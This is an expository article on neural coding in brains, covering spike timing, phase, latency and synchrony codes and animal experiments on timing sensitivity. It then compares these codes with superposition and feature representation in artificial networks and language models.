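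If a place field extends from 20 to 60 centimetres along a track and the phase advances steadily by 9 degrees per centimetre, the spikes have advanced by 90 degrees at 30 centimetres and by 270 degrees at 50. Both places are 10 centimetres from the field's centre, so the cell fires at the same rate in both if its tuning curve is symmetric. The phase therefore distinguishes the two places when the rate does not. The phase advance also creates an order code. Cells whose fields the rat is about to leave have advanced the furthest, so within each theta cycle the cells fire in the order of their fields along the rat's path.

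A neuron can read a phase code only if it is subject to the same rhythm as the neurons sending the spikes. If the oscillation makes it more excitable at the trough, for instance, it will respond more to spikes that arrive then. *Reading spike timing without a clock* (Panzeri, Ince and colleagues, 2014) considers a shared rhythm plausible because slow oscillations are similar across several millimetres of cortex and most connections between cortical neurons are local.

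### How much a spike pattern can carry

The limits in the earlier ten-bin example follow from a general rule. A signal with $M$ distinguishable values can carry at most $\log_2 M$ bits, and only if all the values are equally likely. With $n$ bins that hold at most one spike each, the count has $n + 1$ possible values and the full pattern has $2^n$, so the limits per neuron are

$$I_{\text{count}} \leq \log_2(n+1), \qquad I_{\text{timing}} \leq \log_2 2^n = n.$$

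| Bins | Count code (bits) | Timing code (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.46 | 10 |
| 20 | 4.39 | 20 |
| 100 | 6.66 | 100 |

Halving the bin width doubles the maximum information a timing code can carry but adds less than one bit to the maximum for a count code.

Much of a timing code's advantage over a count code depends on patterns with many spikes. A neuron that fires exactly three times in ten bins can produce 120 patterns, or 6.9 bits. If it fires at most once, it has 11 possible outcomes (ten spike times plus silence), or 3.46 bits. A count code with ten bins has the same limit, but it needs an average of five spikes to reach it, while a latency code needs an average of 0.9. Since spikes use energy, a timing code could be worthwhile even when it carries no extra information.

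Noise keeps real neurons far below these limits. The information that a response $R$ carries about a stimulus $S$ is

$$I(S;R) = H(R) - H(R\mid S),$$

where $H(R)$ measures how much the response varies overall and $H(R\mid S)$ how much it still varies when the stimulus stays the same, both in bits. Suppose a neuron fires one spike, at a time that depends on the stimulus and is equally likely to fall anywhere in a window of length $T$. If the spike also jitters from trial to trial with a standard deviation $\sigma$, much shorter than $T$, the information is approximately

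$$I \approx \log_2\frac{T}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi e}} \approx \log_2\frac{T}{4.13\,\sigma}.$$

In a window of 100 milliseconds, a jitter of 1 millisecond leaves 4.6 bits, a jitter of 3 milliseconds leaves 3.0, and a jitter of 10 milliseconds leaves 1.3. Bin width doesn't appear in the formula because, once bins are narrower than the jitter, narrowing them further increases both terms equally. Real neurons are also limited because they cannot fire again immediately after a spike and rarely sustain the rates that the busiest patterns would require. The stimuli set a limit too, since a response to one of two equally likely stimuli can carry at most one bit about which stimulus it was.

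A large population can make up for the low capacity of a count code. In *Temporal resolution of spike coding in feedforward networks*, Mobille, Sikandar and colleagues (2025) trained simulated spiking networks to reproduce a signal made of a slow wave and a faster one that repeated every 50 milliseconds. They then reconstructed the signal from the middle layer's spikes, using bins of either 5 or 50 milliseconds. With 1,000 neurons in that layer, they recovered only about 8 percentage points less of the signal's variance from the wider bins. With ten neurons, the reconstruction from the wider bins missed the faster wave. Precise timing should therefore matter most where a pathway narrows to a few neurons.

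### How precisely neurons fire

Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, measured the jitter of the spike mechanism. In slices of rat cortex, they blocked the neurons' synapses with drugs and injected the same electrical current into a neuron up to 25 times. With a constant current lasting 0.9 seconds, the neuron fired a similar number of spikes each time, but small errors in the intervals between spikes added up. The timing of the first spike varied by 0.6 milliseconds between repetitions, and that of the last by 31 milliseconds.

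They then added rapid random fluctuations to the current, like those a neuron receives from thousands of synapses, and repeated the same fluctuations on every trial. The spikes now came at nearly the same times in every trial, from start to finish. In their best recordings, all ten neurons fired almost all their spikes in clusters with a standard deviation below 1 millisecond. Precision fell as the fluctuations became slower.

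The difference follows from how a neuron reaches its threshold. If small random disturbances shift its voltage by $\sigma_V$, the time at which it crosses the threshold shifts by about

$$\sigma_t \approx \frac{\sigma_V}{dV/dt},$$

where $dV/dt$ is how fast the voltage is rising. A disturbance of 0.2 millivolts moves the spike by 0.2 milliseconds if the voltage is rising by 1 millivolt per millisecond, but by 10 milliseconds if it is rising fifty times more slowly. *The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision*, a simulation of a hippocampal neuron, found jitter over just this range, with the steepest voltage changes giving the best precision.

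Mainen and Sejnowski say that they isolated one step and did not test the synapses. In the simulated hippocampal neuron, synapses were by far the largest source of noise. A spike arriving at a synapse releases its chemical transmitter only with some probability, and this alone produced an average jitter of 2.5 milliseconds, compared with about 3 from all sources together. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, simulated a piece of rat cortex and found that random transmitter release made the network's activity diverge rapidly between otherwise identical runs. Yet weak input from the thalamus, the relay through which most sensory signals reach the cortex, could briefly overcome the chaos and produce reliable spike times. The 1995 experiment therefore leaves open how often neurons in a working brain receive input reliable enough for precise timing.

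### The window and timescale of a code

A neuron can fire at precise times without using that precision to carry information. Panzeri and colleagues distinguish three quantities in their 2026 review. The maximal temporal precision is the smallest jitter a neuron can achieve when its input repeats exactly, whatever the spikes represent. The encoding time window is the shortest period that contains all the information a neuron provides about a stimulus. The encoding timescale is the coarsest resolution at which one can record the spike times without losing any of that information.

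The neuron described earlier fired at 12, 25 and 31 milliseconds after picture A and at 44, 71 and 93 milliseconds after picture B. If each spike repeats to within a millisecond, the maximal precision is about 1 millisecond. But the encoding timescale for this pair of pictures is 50 milliseconds, because two 50-millisecond bins are enough to distinguish them. The first bin contains three spikes after A and one after B, and the second contains none after A and two after B. If the two responses differed by only a few milliseconds, the timescale would have to be finer.

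Researchers measure the timescale by calculating the information at finer and finer resolutions and noting where it stops increasing. Panzeri and colleagues give these ranges for the primary sensory areas of the cortex.

| Sense | Encoding timescale (ms) |
|---|---|
| Touch | 2–5 |
| Hearing | 5–10 |
| Vision | 10–100 |
| Smell | 10–100 |
| Taste | over 100 |

Neurons in the sense organs and the thalamus use finer timescales, from less than 1 millisecond to a few milliseconds. The timescale also depends on the stimulus and tends to be a few times shorter than the fastest changes in it.

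If a light flickers and a neuron's firing rate follows the flicker, an experimenter needs fine time bins to reconstruct the stimulus, but the neuron may simply be using a rate code with a short window. Panzeri and colleagues therefore call a code temporal only if its encoding window is longer than its encoding timescale, so that the arrangement of spikes within the window carries information. In the flicker example, the two would be equally short, so the code would not count as temporal.

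When an experimenter deflects one of a rat's whiskers, neurons in the barrel cortex, the part of the touch cortex that receives signals from the whiskers, encode which whisker moved. This variable doesn't change over time. The neurons encode it in a window of 30 to 40 milliseconds, with a timescale of 5 milliseconds. Panzeri, Ince and colleagues report that in anaesthetised rats, recording spike times at that resolution gave about 50 per cent more information than counting spikes over the window. Almost all of the information was in the first spike, and later spikes mostly repeated it.

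### Reading a latency without a clock

The whisker experiment measures latency from the moment of deflection. The experimenter's computer recorded that moment but the rat's brain did not, so sceptics have argued that the brain cannot use the code. *Adaptive Spike Threshold Enables Robust and Temporally Precise Neuronal Encoding* uses the pattern 1011 to illustrate the problem, since it could be part of 0101100 or 0001011 depending on when the message begins.

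A downstream neuron can compare when its inputs arrive. Suppose neuron A normally fires 20 milliseconds after a stimulus and neuron B fires after 26. If the cortex is less excitable on some trials and both fire 8 milliseconds late, the difference is still 6 milliseconds. *Neural population coding* notes that shifts in latency are often shared across a population. If the neurons shift independently, the difference changes, so the code works only to the extent that the noise is shared.

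Alternatively, some neurons may signal the start of the stimulus. Panzeri, Ince and colleagues describe recordings from the auditory cortex of awake monkeys that heard natural sounds at unpredictable times. About a quarter of the neurons responded to every sound, after an average of 22 milliseconds and with little variation. The rest were more selective and responded after an average of 72 milliseconds. Timing the selective neurons' spikes from the first response of one unselective neuron preserved most of the information. In a model, pooling about 25 unselective neurons recovered more than 95 per cent of it. A researcher who searched only for neurons with clear preferences would probably have discarded the unselective ones.

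The visual cortex gives a similar result. *Fast Coding of Orientation in Primary Visual Cortex* compares two reference times for measuring the first spikes, which indicate the angle of a line. A reference based on the neurons' own activity worked about as well as the best one the researchers could set from the true stimulus time. Setting the stimulus-based reference too early let in noise from spontaneous spikes, while setting it too late missed informative ones.

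That problem affects count codes too. Panzeri, Ince and colleagues combined recordings from 100 neurons in the part of the barrel cortex that corresponds to one whisker. They measured how well the total spike count indicated whether that whisker or its neighbour had moved. The count over the 50 milliseconds after the deflection gave 0.8 bits out of a possible 1. When they also included the preceding half second, as a decoder might if it didn't know when the stimulus began, spontaneous firing reduced this to 0.3 bits.

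They then looked for any 5-millisecond period in which at least 17 per cent of the neurons fired. This happened 10 to 15 milliseconds after the matching whisker moved, and never after the neighbour moved or during spontaneous activity. Detecting it gave the full 1 bit without using the stimulus time. They had recorded the neurons one at a time, but simulating realistic correlations between them did not change the performance of a related decoder.

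I find this a convincing answer to the objection, but it also blurs the distinction between the codes. With 100 neurons, the presence of the synchronous event identified the whisker, and its exact latency added almost nothing. One could equally describe the reader as counting the whole population's spikes in a very short window and applying a threshold.

Spikes are harder to time during long, continuous sounds, because no single event marks the start. During a 52-second sequence of natural sounds, the neurons' peaks of activity were too varied to provide reliable synchronous events. Panzeri, Ince and colleagues instead divided each cycle of a slow oscillation (2 to 6 cycles per second) in the auditory cortex into quarters and counted a neuron's spikes in each. This gave 40 per cent more information about which part of the sequence was playing than the total count, and 86 per cent of the information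 available with a laboratory clock.

Model neurons can learn to recognise a whole pattern of spikes. *The Chronotron* describes an earlier model, the tempotron, which learns whether to fire based on the precise timing of its inputs. The paper also introduces a model that learns to fire at precise times. Some models strengthen a synapse when its spikes arrive just before the receiving neuron fires and weaken it when they arrive just after. These models can find a repeating pattern hidden among random spikes, without any signal of when it starts.

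### Several signals in one spike train

A neuron can carry different variables at once in different aspects of its spike train, which neuroscientists call multiplexing. Suppose a neuron fires a burst of one to four spikes that begins in one of the four quarters of an oscillation. The number of spikes could encode a sound's loudness and the quarter could encode its source, with 2 bits for each. A downstream neuron that sums spikes over the whole cycle would recover the loudness, while one that is excitable only in a particular quarter would respond to the source. In the hippocampus, phase precession could likewise represent the rat's position within a place field while the firing rate also varied with something else, such as running speed.

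In the barrel cortex, the presence of a synchronous response indicates which whisker moved, and its timing indicates when. In Crook and colleagues' model, a single spike train carries several signals, each encoded as a different interval between spikes that a synapse tuned to that interval can pick out.

Samiei and colleagues found recurring counting periods, which they call brackets, in mouse visual areas. Brackets combine rate and timing codes because a spike count is sufficient within each bracket, but the decoder has to know when one bracket ends and the next begins. The images that the researchers could decode best changed from one bracket to the next. Decoding was also better when they counted spikes separately within each observed bracket than when they did the same with random boundaries.

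Multiplexing makes negative results harder to interpret. Even if a researcher can decode a stimulus perfectly from spike counts, spike times may still carry information about something the experiment didn't vary.

### Binding by synchrony

The most ambitious claim about spike timing is that it solves the binding problem, the ambiguity that arises when a shared code represents two objects at once, such as a red square and a green circle. Christoph von der Malsburg proposed in 1981 that the brain solves it by synchronising the neurons that represent features of the same object. The neurons for red and square might fire together at 5, 30 and 55 milliseconds, and those for green and circle at 15, 40 and 65. If the two objects swapped colours, the firing rates would stay the same, but the neurons for red would fire with those for circle, and the neurons for green with those for square.

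Gray, König, Engel and Singer (1989) found evidence consistent with this idea in the visual cortex of cats. Neurons several millimetres apart fired in synchrony when one long bar swept across the areas they responded to. They synchronised less when two separate bars moved in the same direction, and not at all when the bars moved in opposite directions. Synchrony seemed to depend on whether the stimuli belonged to one object.

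In *Synchrony Unbound*, Shadlen and Movshon (1999) argued that even if synchrony labels the neurons that belong together, it doesn't explain how the brain works out which neurons those are. They also doubted that cortical neurons could detect this synchrony. A neuron with 3,000 inputs, each firing ten times per second, receives about 30 spikes every millisecond, with a standard deviation of at least five, so ten extra synchronous spikes would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary fluctuation. Since neurons with common inputs tend to fire together, some synchrony would occur even if it had no function. Mazurek and Shadlen treat it mainly as a drawback, because it limits the benefit of averaging.

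Direct tests have also produced evidence against the hypothesis. Thiele and Stoner (2003) showed monkeys two overlapping sets of stripes that could look like either one moving surface or two surfaces sliding over each other. Synchrony between neurons in the motion area MT did not depend on which arrangement the monkeys saw.

The claim that synchrony helps signals travel has better support. Panzeri and colleagues point out that when the effect of each spike fades quickly, spikes that arrive together are more likely to make a downstream neuron fire. They cite an experiment in which mice detected the artificial activation of a small group of neurons more easily when the neurons fired within about 10 milliseconds of each other. This requires only that the brain responds more strongly to synchronous spikes, not that synchrony labels objects.

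### Whether animals can use the timing

Experimenters can create a timing difference directly in the brain and test whether an animal learns to respond to it. Yang and Zador (2012), in *Differences in sensitivity to neural timing among cortical areas*, delivered pairs of electrical pulses to the cortex of rats and measured the smallest delay the rats could detect. It was 1 millisecond in the barrel cortex and 15 milliseconds in the visual cortex. In an earlier conference report, Yang and Zador (2010) found a limit of 3 milliseconds in the auditory cortex, and rats failed to detect a 5-millisecond delay in the visual cortex. The senses fall in the same order when ranked by their encoding timescales. Sensitivity also depends on experience, since clipping the rats' whiskers impaired their use of fine timing in the barrel cortex and training partly restored it.

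In *Perception of Odors Linked to Precise Timing in the Olfactory System*, Rebello, McTavish and colleagues (2014) used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to study glomeruli in mice. Glomeruli are small clusters in the olfactory bulb that each collect signals from one type of smell receptor. A real odour activates them one after another over 10 to 200 milliseconds. The mice could distinguish artificial patterns whose timing differed by as little as 13 milliseconds. In other experiments, mice could also tell when in the sniff cycle a single glomerulus had been active, so the sniff may provide the reference time that a latency code needs.

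These experiments set a limit on what an animal can detect, but they do not show that it normally relies on such differences. An electrical pulse also makes many neighbouring neurons fire at once, which natural stimuli may rarely do.

Bagur, Bourg and colleagues (2025), in *A spatial code for temporal information is necessary for efficient sensory learning*, got a very different result with slower patterns. They used light to activate two spots in the auditory cortex of mice, A then B or B then A, for 250 milliseconds each. Only the order differed, and each neuron fired about the same number of spikes in both cases. In another task, they stimulated a single spot with one of two rhythms, again with nearly equal spike counts. A computer decoder that used 10-millisecond bins could easily distinguish the patterns in both tasks.

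None of the mice had learned either task after 2,500 trials, and with up to 6,000 trials only two of seven did slightly better than chance at identifying the order of the spots. By contrast, they took about 700 trials to learn to distinguish spot A from spot B, and only about 70 to distinguish two rhythms that also differed in firing rate.

The shorter delay may explain why rats could use a timing difference of 1 millisecond when mice could not use one of 250 milliseconds. When two groups of cortical neurons are active close together in time, they affect each other through their connections, so the order in which they start can change which neurons fire and how much. Bagur and colleagues chose 250 milliseconds partly to minimise this effect. The rats may therefore have relied on a local circuit that had already turned the timing into a difference in firing rates.

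Mice learn to distinguish sounds that differ only in the order of their parts, such as a rising and a falling sweep. To find out how, Bagur and colleagues recorded responses to 140 sounds at several stages of the auditory system. In the inferior colliculus, an early stage in the midbrain, neurons that responded to a rising sweep usually responded about as strongly to a falling one, but with different timing. In the auditory cortex, many neurons responded to only one of the two. The cortex kept the timing information and added a code based on which neurons fire and how much.

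Artificial networks developed a similar code. Bagur and colleagues trained convolutional networks to sort sounds into categories, and the average activations of units in the deeper layers came to distinguish sounds that differed only in their temporal structure. This happened even when the network kept its full time resolution in every layer, but not in a network trained to compress and clean up sounds without categorising them.

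## How artificial networks store more features than they have units

The artificial networks that Bagur and colleagues trained had no spikes, so differences in timing had to show up in which units were active and how strongly. A language model has no spikes either. At a given layer and token, it has a fixed number of activations, and if it represents more features than that, some features have to share activations. Neuroscientists described several ways of sharing long before language models existed.

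### Four codes for a coloured shape

In 1989 Simon Thorpe, who also proposed the order code, compared four ways to represent an object with one of four shapes and one of four colours, which makes 16 possible objects. His units were binary (on or off).

The local code needs 16 units, one per object, such as a "red circle" unit. The semi-local code has four colour units and four shape units, and turns on one of each. The distributed code gives each object its own on-off pattern over four units, which have $2^4 = 16$ possible patterns. In the semi-distributed code, the colours share one group of units and the shapes share another. For instance, units A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square.

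Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that the single scale suggested by Thorpe's names, from local to distributed, mixes up two strategies. Composition represents an object as a combination of independent features, as the semi-local code does. Superposition overlaps the patterns for different things so that they fit into fewer units, and the distributed code does this as much as possible. The semi-distributed code uses both strategies.

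The strategies compete because they draw on the same supply of patterns. With $m$ binary units there are $2^m$ patterns. Representing $n$ features that can occur in any combination takes $2^n$ patterns, so $m$ units can hold only $m$ such features. If only one feature is ever present at a time, each pattern can stand for a different feature. Ten units can therefore hold ten features that combine freely, or 1,024 that never occur together. Olah points out that a compromise is possible when most features are absent most of the time, because most combinations then rarely occur and a network can use their patterns for something else.

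The codes also differ in what a later unit can pick out with a weighted sum and a threshold. Suppose the later unit should respond to black circles and white triangles, but not to black triangles or white circles. In the local code, it only needs positive weights from two units. In the semi-local code, no weights work, because the two wanted objects together activate the same four units, once each, as the two unwanted ones. The weighted sums for each pair therefore add up to the same total, so the wanted objects cannot both be above a threshold that both unwanted ones stay below. In the distributed code, a weighted sum generally can't even pick out a colour.

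The semi-local code has a different advantage. A readout that has learned "red" from circles and squares will also work on a red triangle, whereas in the local code it would need a new weight for each shape. A linear probe could still find "red" in the local code by summing the four units for red objects. Olah doesn't think the local code should count as having a "red" feature, so a successful probe can mislead a researcher about which features a network uses.

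When two objects appear together, the local code turns on two units without confusion. The semi-local code turns on units for two colours and two shapes, but it has a binding problem because it doesn't show which colour belongs to which shape. The distributed code does worse because it can indicate an object that isn't there. If a red circle is 0011 and a blue square is 0101, the two together produce 0111, which is the pattern for a third object.

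### Five features in two dimensions

Activations are graded, so a network can represent features as directions instead of on-off patterns. Take $n$ features with values $f_1, \dots, f_n$, where zero means absent, and $m$ activations, with $m$ smaller than $n$. The usual model is

$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{f} = \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{w}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$, a column of the matrix $W$, is the direction for feature $i$. All the features here are present at the same moment, although a network that processes sequences may also overlap features from different moments.

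The model assumes that the activations for different features add together. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues tested this on an image-processing network in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025). They gave it a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both, and the first two sets of activations added up to roughly the third. The same held across ten such examples, but not when they added the pictures' pixels instead. Paul Smolensky's 1990 definition of superposition requires only this kind of addition, so it also covers codes in which every feature has its own dimension. Interpretability researchers generally reserve the word for codes with more features than dimensions.

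The simplest way to read feature $i$ is to multiply the activations by its own direction and add up the results. If all directions have length 1, this gives

$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{h} = f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} f_j\,(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j).$$

The second term is interference. It is zero if the directions are all at right angles to each other, but at most $m$ directions can be at right angles in $m$ dimensions.

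Suppose a network with two units has to represent five features of a text: whether it is French, whether it is poetry, and whether it is about law, chess or football. It can assign each feature a direction, with the five directions pointing in that order to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring directions overlap by $\cos 72° = 0.31$ and the others by $\cos 144° = -0.81$. If a text is French and has none of the other features, the reading is therefore 1 for French, but also 0.31 for both poetry and football.

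A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, removes the negative readings without changing the true reading. To remove the unwanted positive readings as well, the network can first subtract 0.31 from every reading (a bias of −0.31), which also reduces the true reading from 1 to 0.69. Each cell in the table gives the plain reading, followed by the reading after the bias and the ReLU.

| Feature | French only | French and poetry | French and law |
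|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.00 → 0.69 | 1.31 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0 |
| Poetry | 0.31 → 0 | 1.31 → 1.00 | 0.62 → 0.31 |
| Law | −0.81 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 | 0.19 → 0 |
| Chess | −0.81 → 0 | −1.62 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 |
| Football | 0.31 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 |

The directions for French and poetry are adjacent, so when a text contains both, each raises the other's reading and both appear correctly in the output. If a text contains French and law, whose directions are 144 degrees apart, the two nearly cancel and neither appears in the output. Poetry appears instead, because its direction lies between theirs, even though the text contains no poetry.

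A network can partly repair the shrinkage by making the directions longer. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, a lone feature with a value of 1 comes back as exactly 1. But a feature with a value of 0.5 comes back as 0.28, because the bias subtracts the same amount from weak features as from strong ones.

### Why rare features can share

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them using the same directions, a bias and a ReLU. Each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. When five features of differing importance were each usually present, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more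 of them. When five equally important features were each present 5 per cent of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon.

The rarer features are, the less often they occur together. If each of the five features is present half the time, independently of the others, only 16 per cent of the inputs with any feature at all have exactly one. This rises to 90 per cent if each is present 5 per cent of the time, and to 98 per cent if each is present 1 per cent of the time. The pentagon works well for inputs with one feature, so it becomes more useful as features become rarer.

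When Elhage and colleagues removed the ReLU, their networks never stored more features than they had dimensions. The pentagon shows why. Suppose exactly one of the five features is present, with a value of 1. Without the bias and ReLU, the five readings have a total squared error of 1.5, which is worse than the error of 1 from answering zero every time. Multiplying all the readings by 0.4, the best a weighted sum can do, lowers the error to 0.6. But a network that stored two of the features perfectly and ignored the other three would also have an average error of 0.6, so storing the extra features doesn't reduce the error without a nonlinear step. With the bias and the ReLU, the error falls to about 0.1.

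A feature's importance also affects how it is stored. In larger versions, the networks represented some features in dimensions of their own, put others in shared dimensions and left out the rest, with sharp transitions between the three outcomes. Features that shared dimensions often formed regular shapes: opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that these shapes were at least partly specific to the toy model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, reports that the arrangement changes with the training objective and with correlations between features.

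### How the answer depends on the decoder

Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example, with two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the single activation is

$$h = f_1 - f_2.$$

One decoder uses a ReLU and takes the positive part of $h$ as the first feature and the positive part of $-h$ as the second. It is wrong only when both features are present, since they then cancel. Shi and colleagues measure its success by $R^2$, the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains, which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average. For each feature,

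$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 0.89 if the features are present 10 per cent of the time and 0.99 if they are present 1 per cent of the time.

No linear decoder can achieve an $R^2$ above 0.5, however rare the features are, because half of the variance of $h$ comes from the other feature and a linear decoder can't separate the two halves. A researcher who used a linear decoder to estimate the features' values could conclude that the network stores each of them badly, even though a single ReLU recovers both almost perfectly. A linear probe that only has to detect whether a feature is present does much better, because it compares $h$ with a threshold, which is a nonlinear step. A threshold of one half gives the right answer about the first feature unless both are present.

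Sometimes no decoder can recover the original features, because different combinations of features produce identical activations. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. Red, green and blue are placed in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each colour is represented as a mixture of the three. A dark red (one third red, with no green or blue) then lands on the same point as a salmon pink made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue. If every colour uses at most two of the three primaries, each point corresponds to only one colour, but salmon and white are no longer allowed.

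The French legal text in the pentagon falls between these cases. Its activations point in the poetry direction with a length of 0.62. If features can have any value, a slightly poetic text would produce the same activations, so a decoder couldn't tell the two apart. If features are always 0 or 1, poetry alone would have a length of 1, so a decoder that tried combinations of features could work out that the text was French and about law.

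In larger networks, the number of dimensions needed when up to $k$ of $n$ features are present at once depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues report that this number grows almost as fast as $k^2$ for a single linear readout that must work for every such combination of features. A decoder that searches for a sparse combination of features matching the activations needs only about $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions, provided the feature directions are suitable. Doubling $k$ roughly quadruples the number of dimensions needed for the linear readout and roughly doubles it for the sparse decoder.

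Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied a weighted sum followed by a bias and a ReLU, which is closer to what one layer of a network can compute. They required only that it identify which of $n$ possible features are present in an $m$-dimensional representation. With well-chosen feature directions, it can do this for every combination of up to about $\sqrt{m}$ features. If the features present are chosen at random, the limit rises to about $m/\log n$ with high probability. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 dimensions and a million possible features give a limit of about 100 features for every combination to work, and about 700 for random combinations.

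A researcher with an elaborate search procedure may recover information that the next layer of the network cannot use. A linear estimate of a feature's value may also miss information that the next layer can extract with its nonlinear functions.

### Interference compared with random noise

The equation $\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{f}$ also describes the motor cortex. Because of the cosine tuning that Georgopoulos and colleagues found, the changes from baseline in the firing rates of 224 neurons were a matrix times the movement's three coordinates, plus noise. This matrix is tall because there are far more neurons than variables, unlike the pentagon's wide matrix, which has more features than units.

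The five readings from the pentagon are shaped like five cosine tuning curves with preferred directions 72 degrees apart. A neuron's response to a movement 72 degrees from its preferred direction is useful evidence about where the arm is going. But the poetry direction is 72 degrees from the French direction only because the network had to put it somewhere, so a response to French along the poetry direction is a false alarm.

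| | Rate population code | Features in superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Typical arrangement | Many neurons, few variables | Few units, many features |
| Main source of error | Random variation in spike counts | Other features in the same input |
| Same input repeated | A different error each time | The same error each time |
| Effect of adding units | Independent noise averages out | Directions can overlap less |
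| Errors no decoder can remove | Noise that looks like a change in the stimulus | Features that add up to another feature's direction |

In a large network the two kinds of error can look similar. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03. If $k$ other features are present with a value of 1, their small overlaps add up to an interference of typical size

$$\sqrt{k/m},$$

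which is 0.14 for 20 features and 0.45 for 200. Doubling the number of dimensions reduces it by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, exactly as doubling the number of neurons does for independent noise. This offers one reason why a feature in a network without noisy components might involve many units. Only $m$ features can have a unit to themselves, but a great many more can have directions that overlap slightly if each direction uses many units.

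A neuroscientist can reduce noise by averaging over repeated trials, but running a language model again on the same text produces the same interference, apart from tiny rounding errors. If a French legal text produces a false reading of poetry, similar texts will too. To find interference, researchers therefore need to vary the other features in the input while keeping the one of interest fixed.

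The theory of shared noise in population coding also applies well to artificial networks. A linear probe with the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{f}'$ from that theory learns to subtract whatever tends to vary in its training texts. In a network with superposition, much of that variation comes from other features. If new texts contain a different mixture of features, the covariance $\Sigma$ changes and the old weights may no longer cancel the interference. A probe that detects French accurately in news articles could fail on legal contracts even though the model represents French the same way in both.

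The two theories are most similar in the last row of the table. When the French and law features are both active, they shift the pentagon's activations exactly along the poetry direction, just as the differential correlations described by Moreno-Bote and colleagues mimic a small change in the stimulus. A brain with such noise cannot gain much by adding neurons that share it, but a network designer can fix the problem by adding a dimension and moving the directions apart.

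*Unconscious Biases in Neural Populations Coding Multiple Stimuli* lists the number of stimuli, tuning curves and noise correlations among the factors that affect how accurately a neural population codes, and cites a theoretical study by Orhan and Ma (2015). Experiments suggest that a neuron's response to two objects is often a mixture of its responses to each alone. Orhan and Ma found that common forms of mixing can severely impair a decoder's ability to recover the individual objects, usually more than a large increase in neural noise would. The impairment grows with the number of objects.

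Suppose two neurons respond to objects with strengths $a$ and $b$. If both neurons respond with $(a+b)/2$, the individual strengths are lost. If they instead respond with

$$r_1 = 0.7a + 0.3b, \qquad r_2 = 0.3a + 0.7b,$$

a decoder can recover the first strength as $a = (0.7r_1 - 0.3r_2)/0.4$. But this also multiplies the standard deviation of any independent noise in the neurons by 1.9. Orhan and Ma likewise found that differences in mixing between neurons help, but only partly.

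In a network without noise, the same unmixing introduces no error, so the three-unit code for French, poetry and law in the first section had exact readouts even though its directions overlapped. Overlap alone does not stop an artificial network from recovering its features, as long as the network has enough dimensions for them.

### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists also use the term mixed selectivity for neurons that respond to several variables. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti, Barak and colleagues studied it in monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Many neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and working memory, responded to seemingly disordered mixtures of task variables. The researchers argued that this disorder is useful because it lets later neurons compute more functions with a simple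 weighted sum.

This works only if the mixing is nonlinear. Suppose one neuron fires when $a$ is true and another when $b$ is true, each with a rate of 0 or 1. A third neuron that fires in proportion to $a + b$ adds nothing new, because its rate follows from the other two. But if it fires only when $a$ and $b$ are both true, a later neuron can compute the exclusive-or of $a$ and $b$ as

$$r_1 + r_2 - 2r_3,$$

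which no weighted sum of the first two rates can do. The four combinations of $a$ and $b$ now occupy three dimensions instead of two. Rigotti and colleagues found high-dimensional activity of this kind in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. Its dimensionality collapsed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

Mixed selectivity and superposition look alike in recordings from a single unit, because in both cases the unit responds to several things. But nonlinear mixing uses more dimensions than there are variables, whereas superposition represents more features than there are dimensions. In Thorpe's terms, a neuron that responds only to the combination of $a$ and $b$ is a step towards the local code, which has units for combinations such as "red circle". Researchers can often distinguish the two cases by presenting the variables separately and then together. The input to a unit changes by the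 sum of the separate changes if the code is additive, but not if the mixing is nonlinear.

Mixed selectivity also helps the brain cope with noise. Johnston (2020) found that populations with nonlinear mixed selectivity led to far fewer decoding errors than populations without it, even with the same number of spikes. Artificial networks have no spike noise, so this benefit gives no reason to expect the same codes in a language model. The benefit that Rigotti and colleagues described carries over, because the units of an artificial network also start from weighted sums.

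High dimensionality can also limit generalisation. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* followed neurons over several days while animals learned a complex task. At first the neurons' selectivity was random and nonlinearly mixed, and the population distinguished many conditions. As learning progressed, the activity became low-dimensional and more structured, and the animals could apply the learned rule to new stimuli. Rigotti and colleagues' result therefore does not always hold in the prefrontal cortex. The trade-off resembles the one between Thorpe's local code, which lets a readout select any set of objects, and his semi-local code, which generalises to new combinations.

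### What the link to population codes amounts to

Elhage and colleagues described superposition as very closely related to distributed, dense and population codes in neuroscience. They also said that neuroscientists use "distributed" in at least two senses, which correspond to what Olah calls composition and superposition. The main difference they saw was that how often features occur together is central to their theory, and they had not found this emphasis in the neuroscience they had read.

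Their examples show why this matters. A monkey can reach for only one of several well-separated targets at a time, so its motor cortex could use a very dense code without collisions. Neurons in the visual system that encode coarse and fine patterns have to handle images that contain patterns of every scale at once, so superposition would work badly for them. A researcher who knows only that a population is "distributed" can't tell which situation applies.

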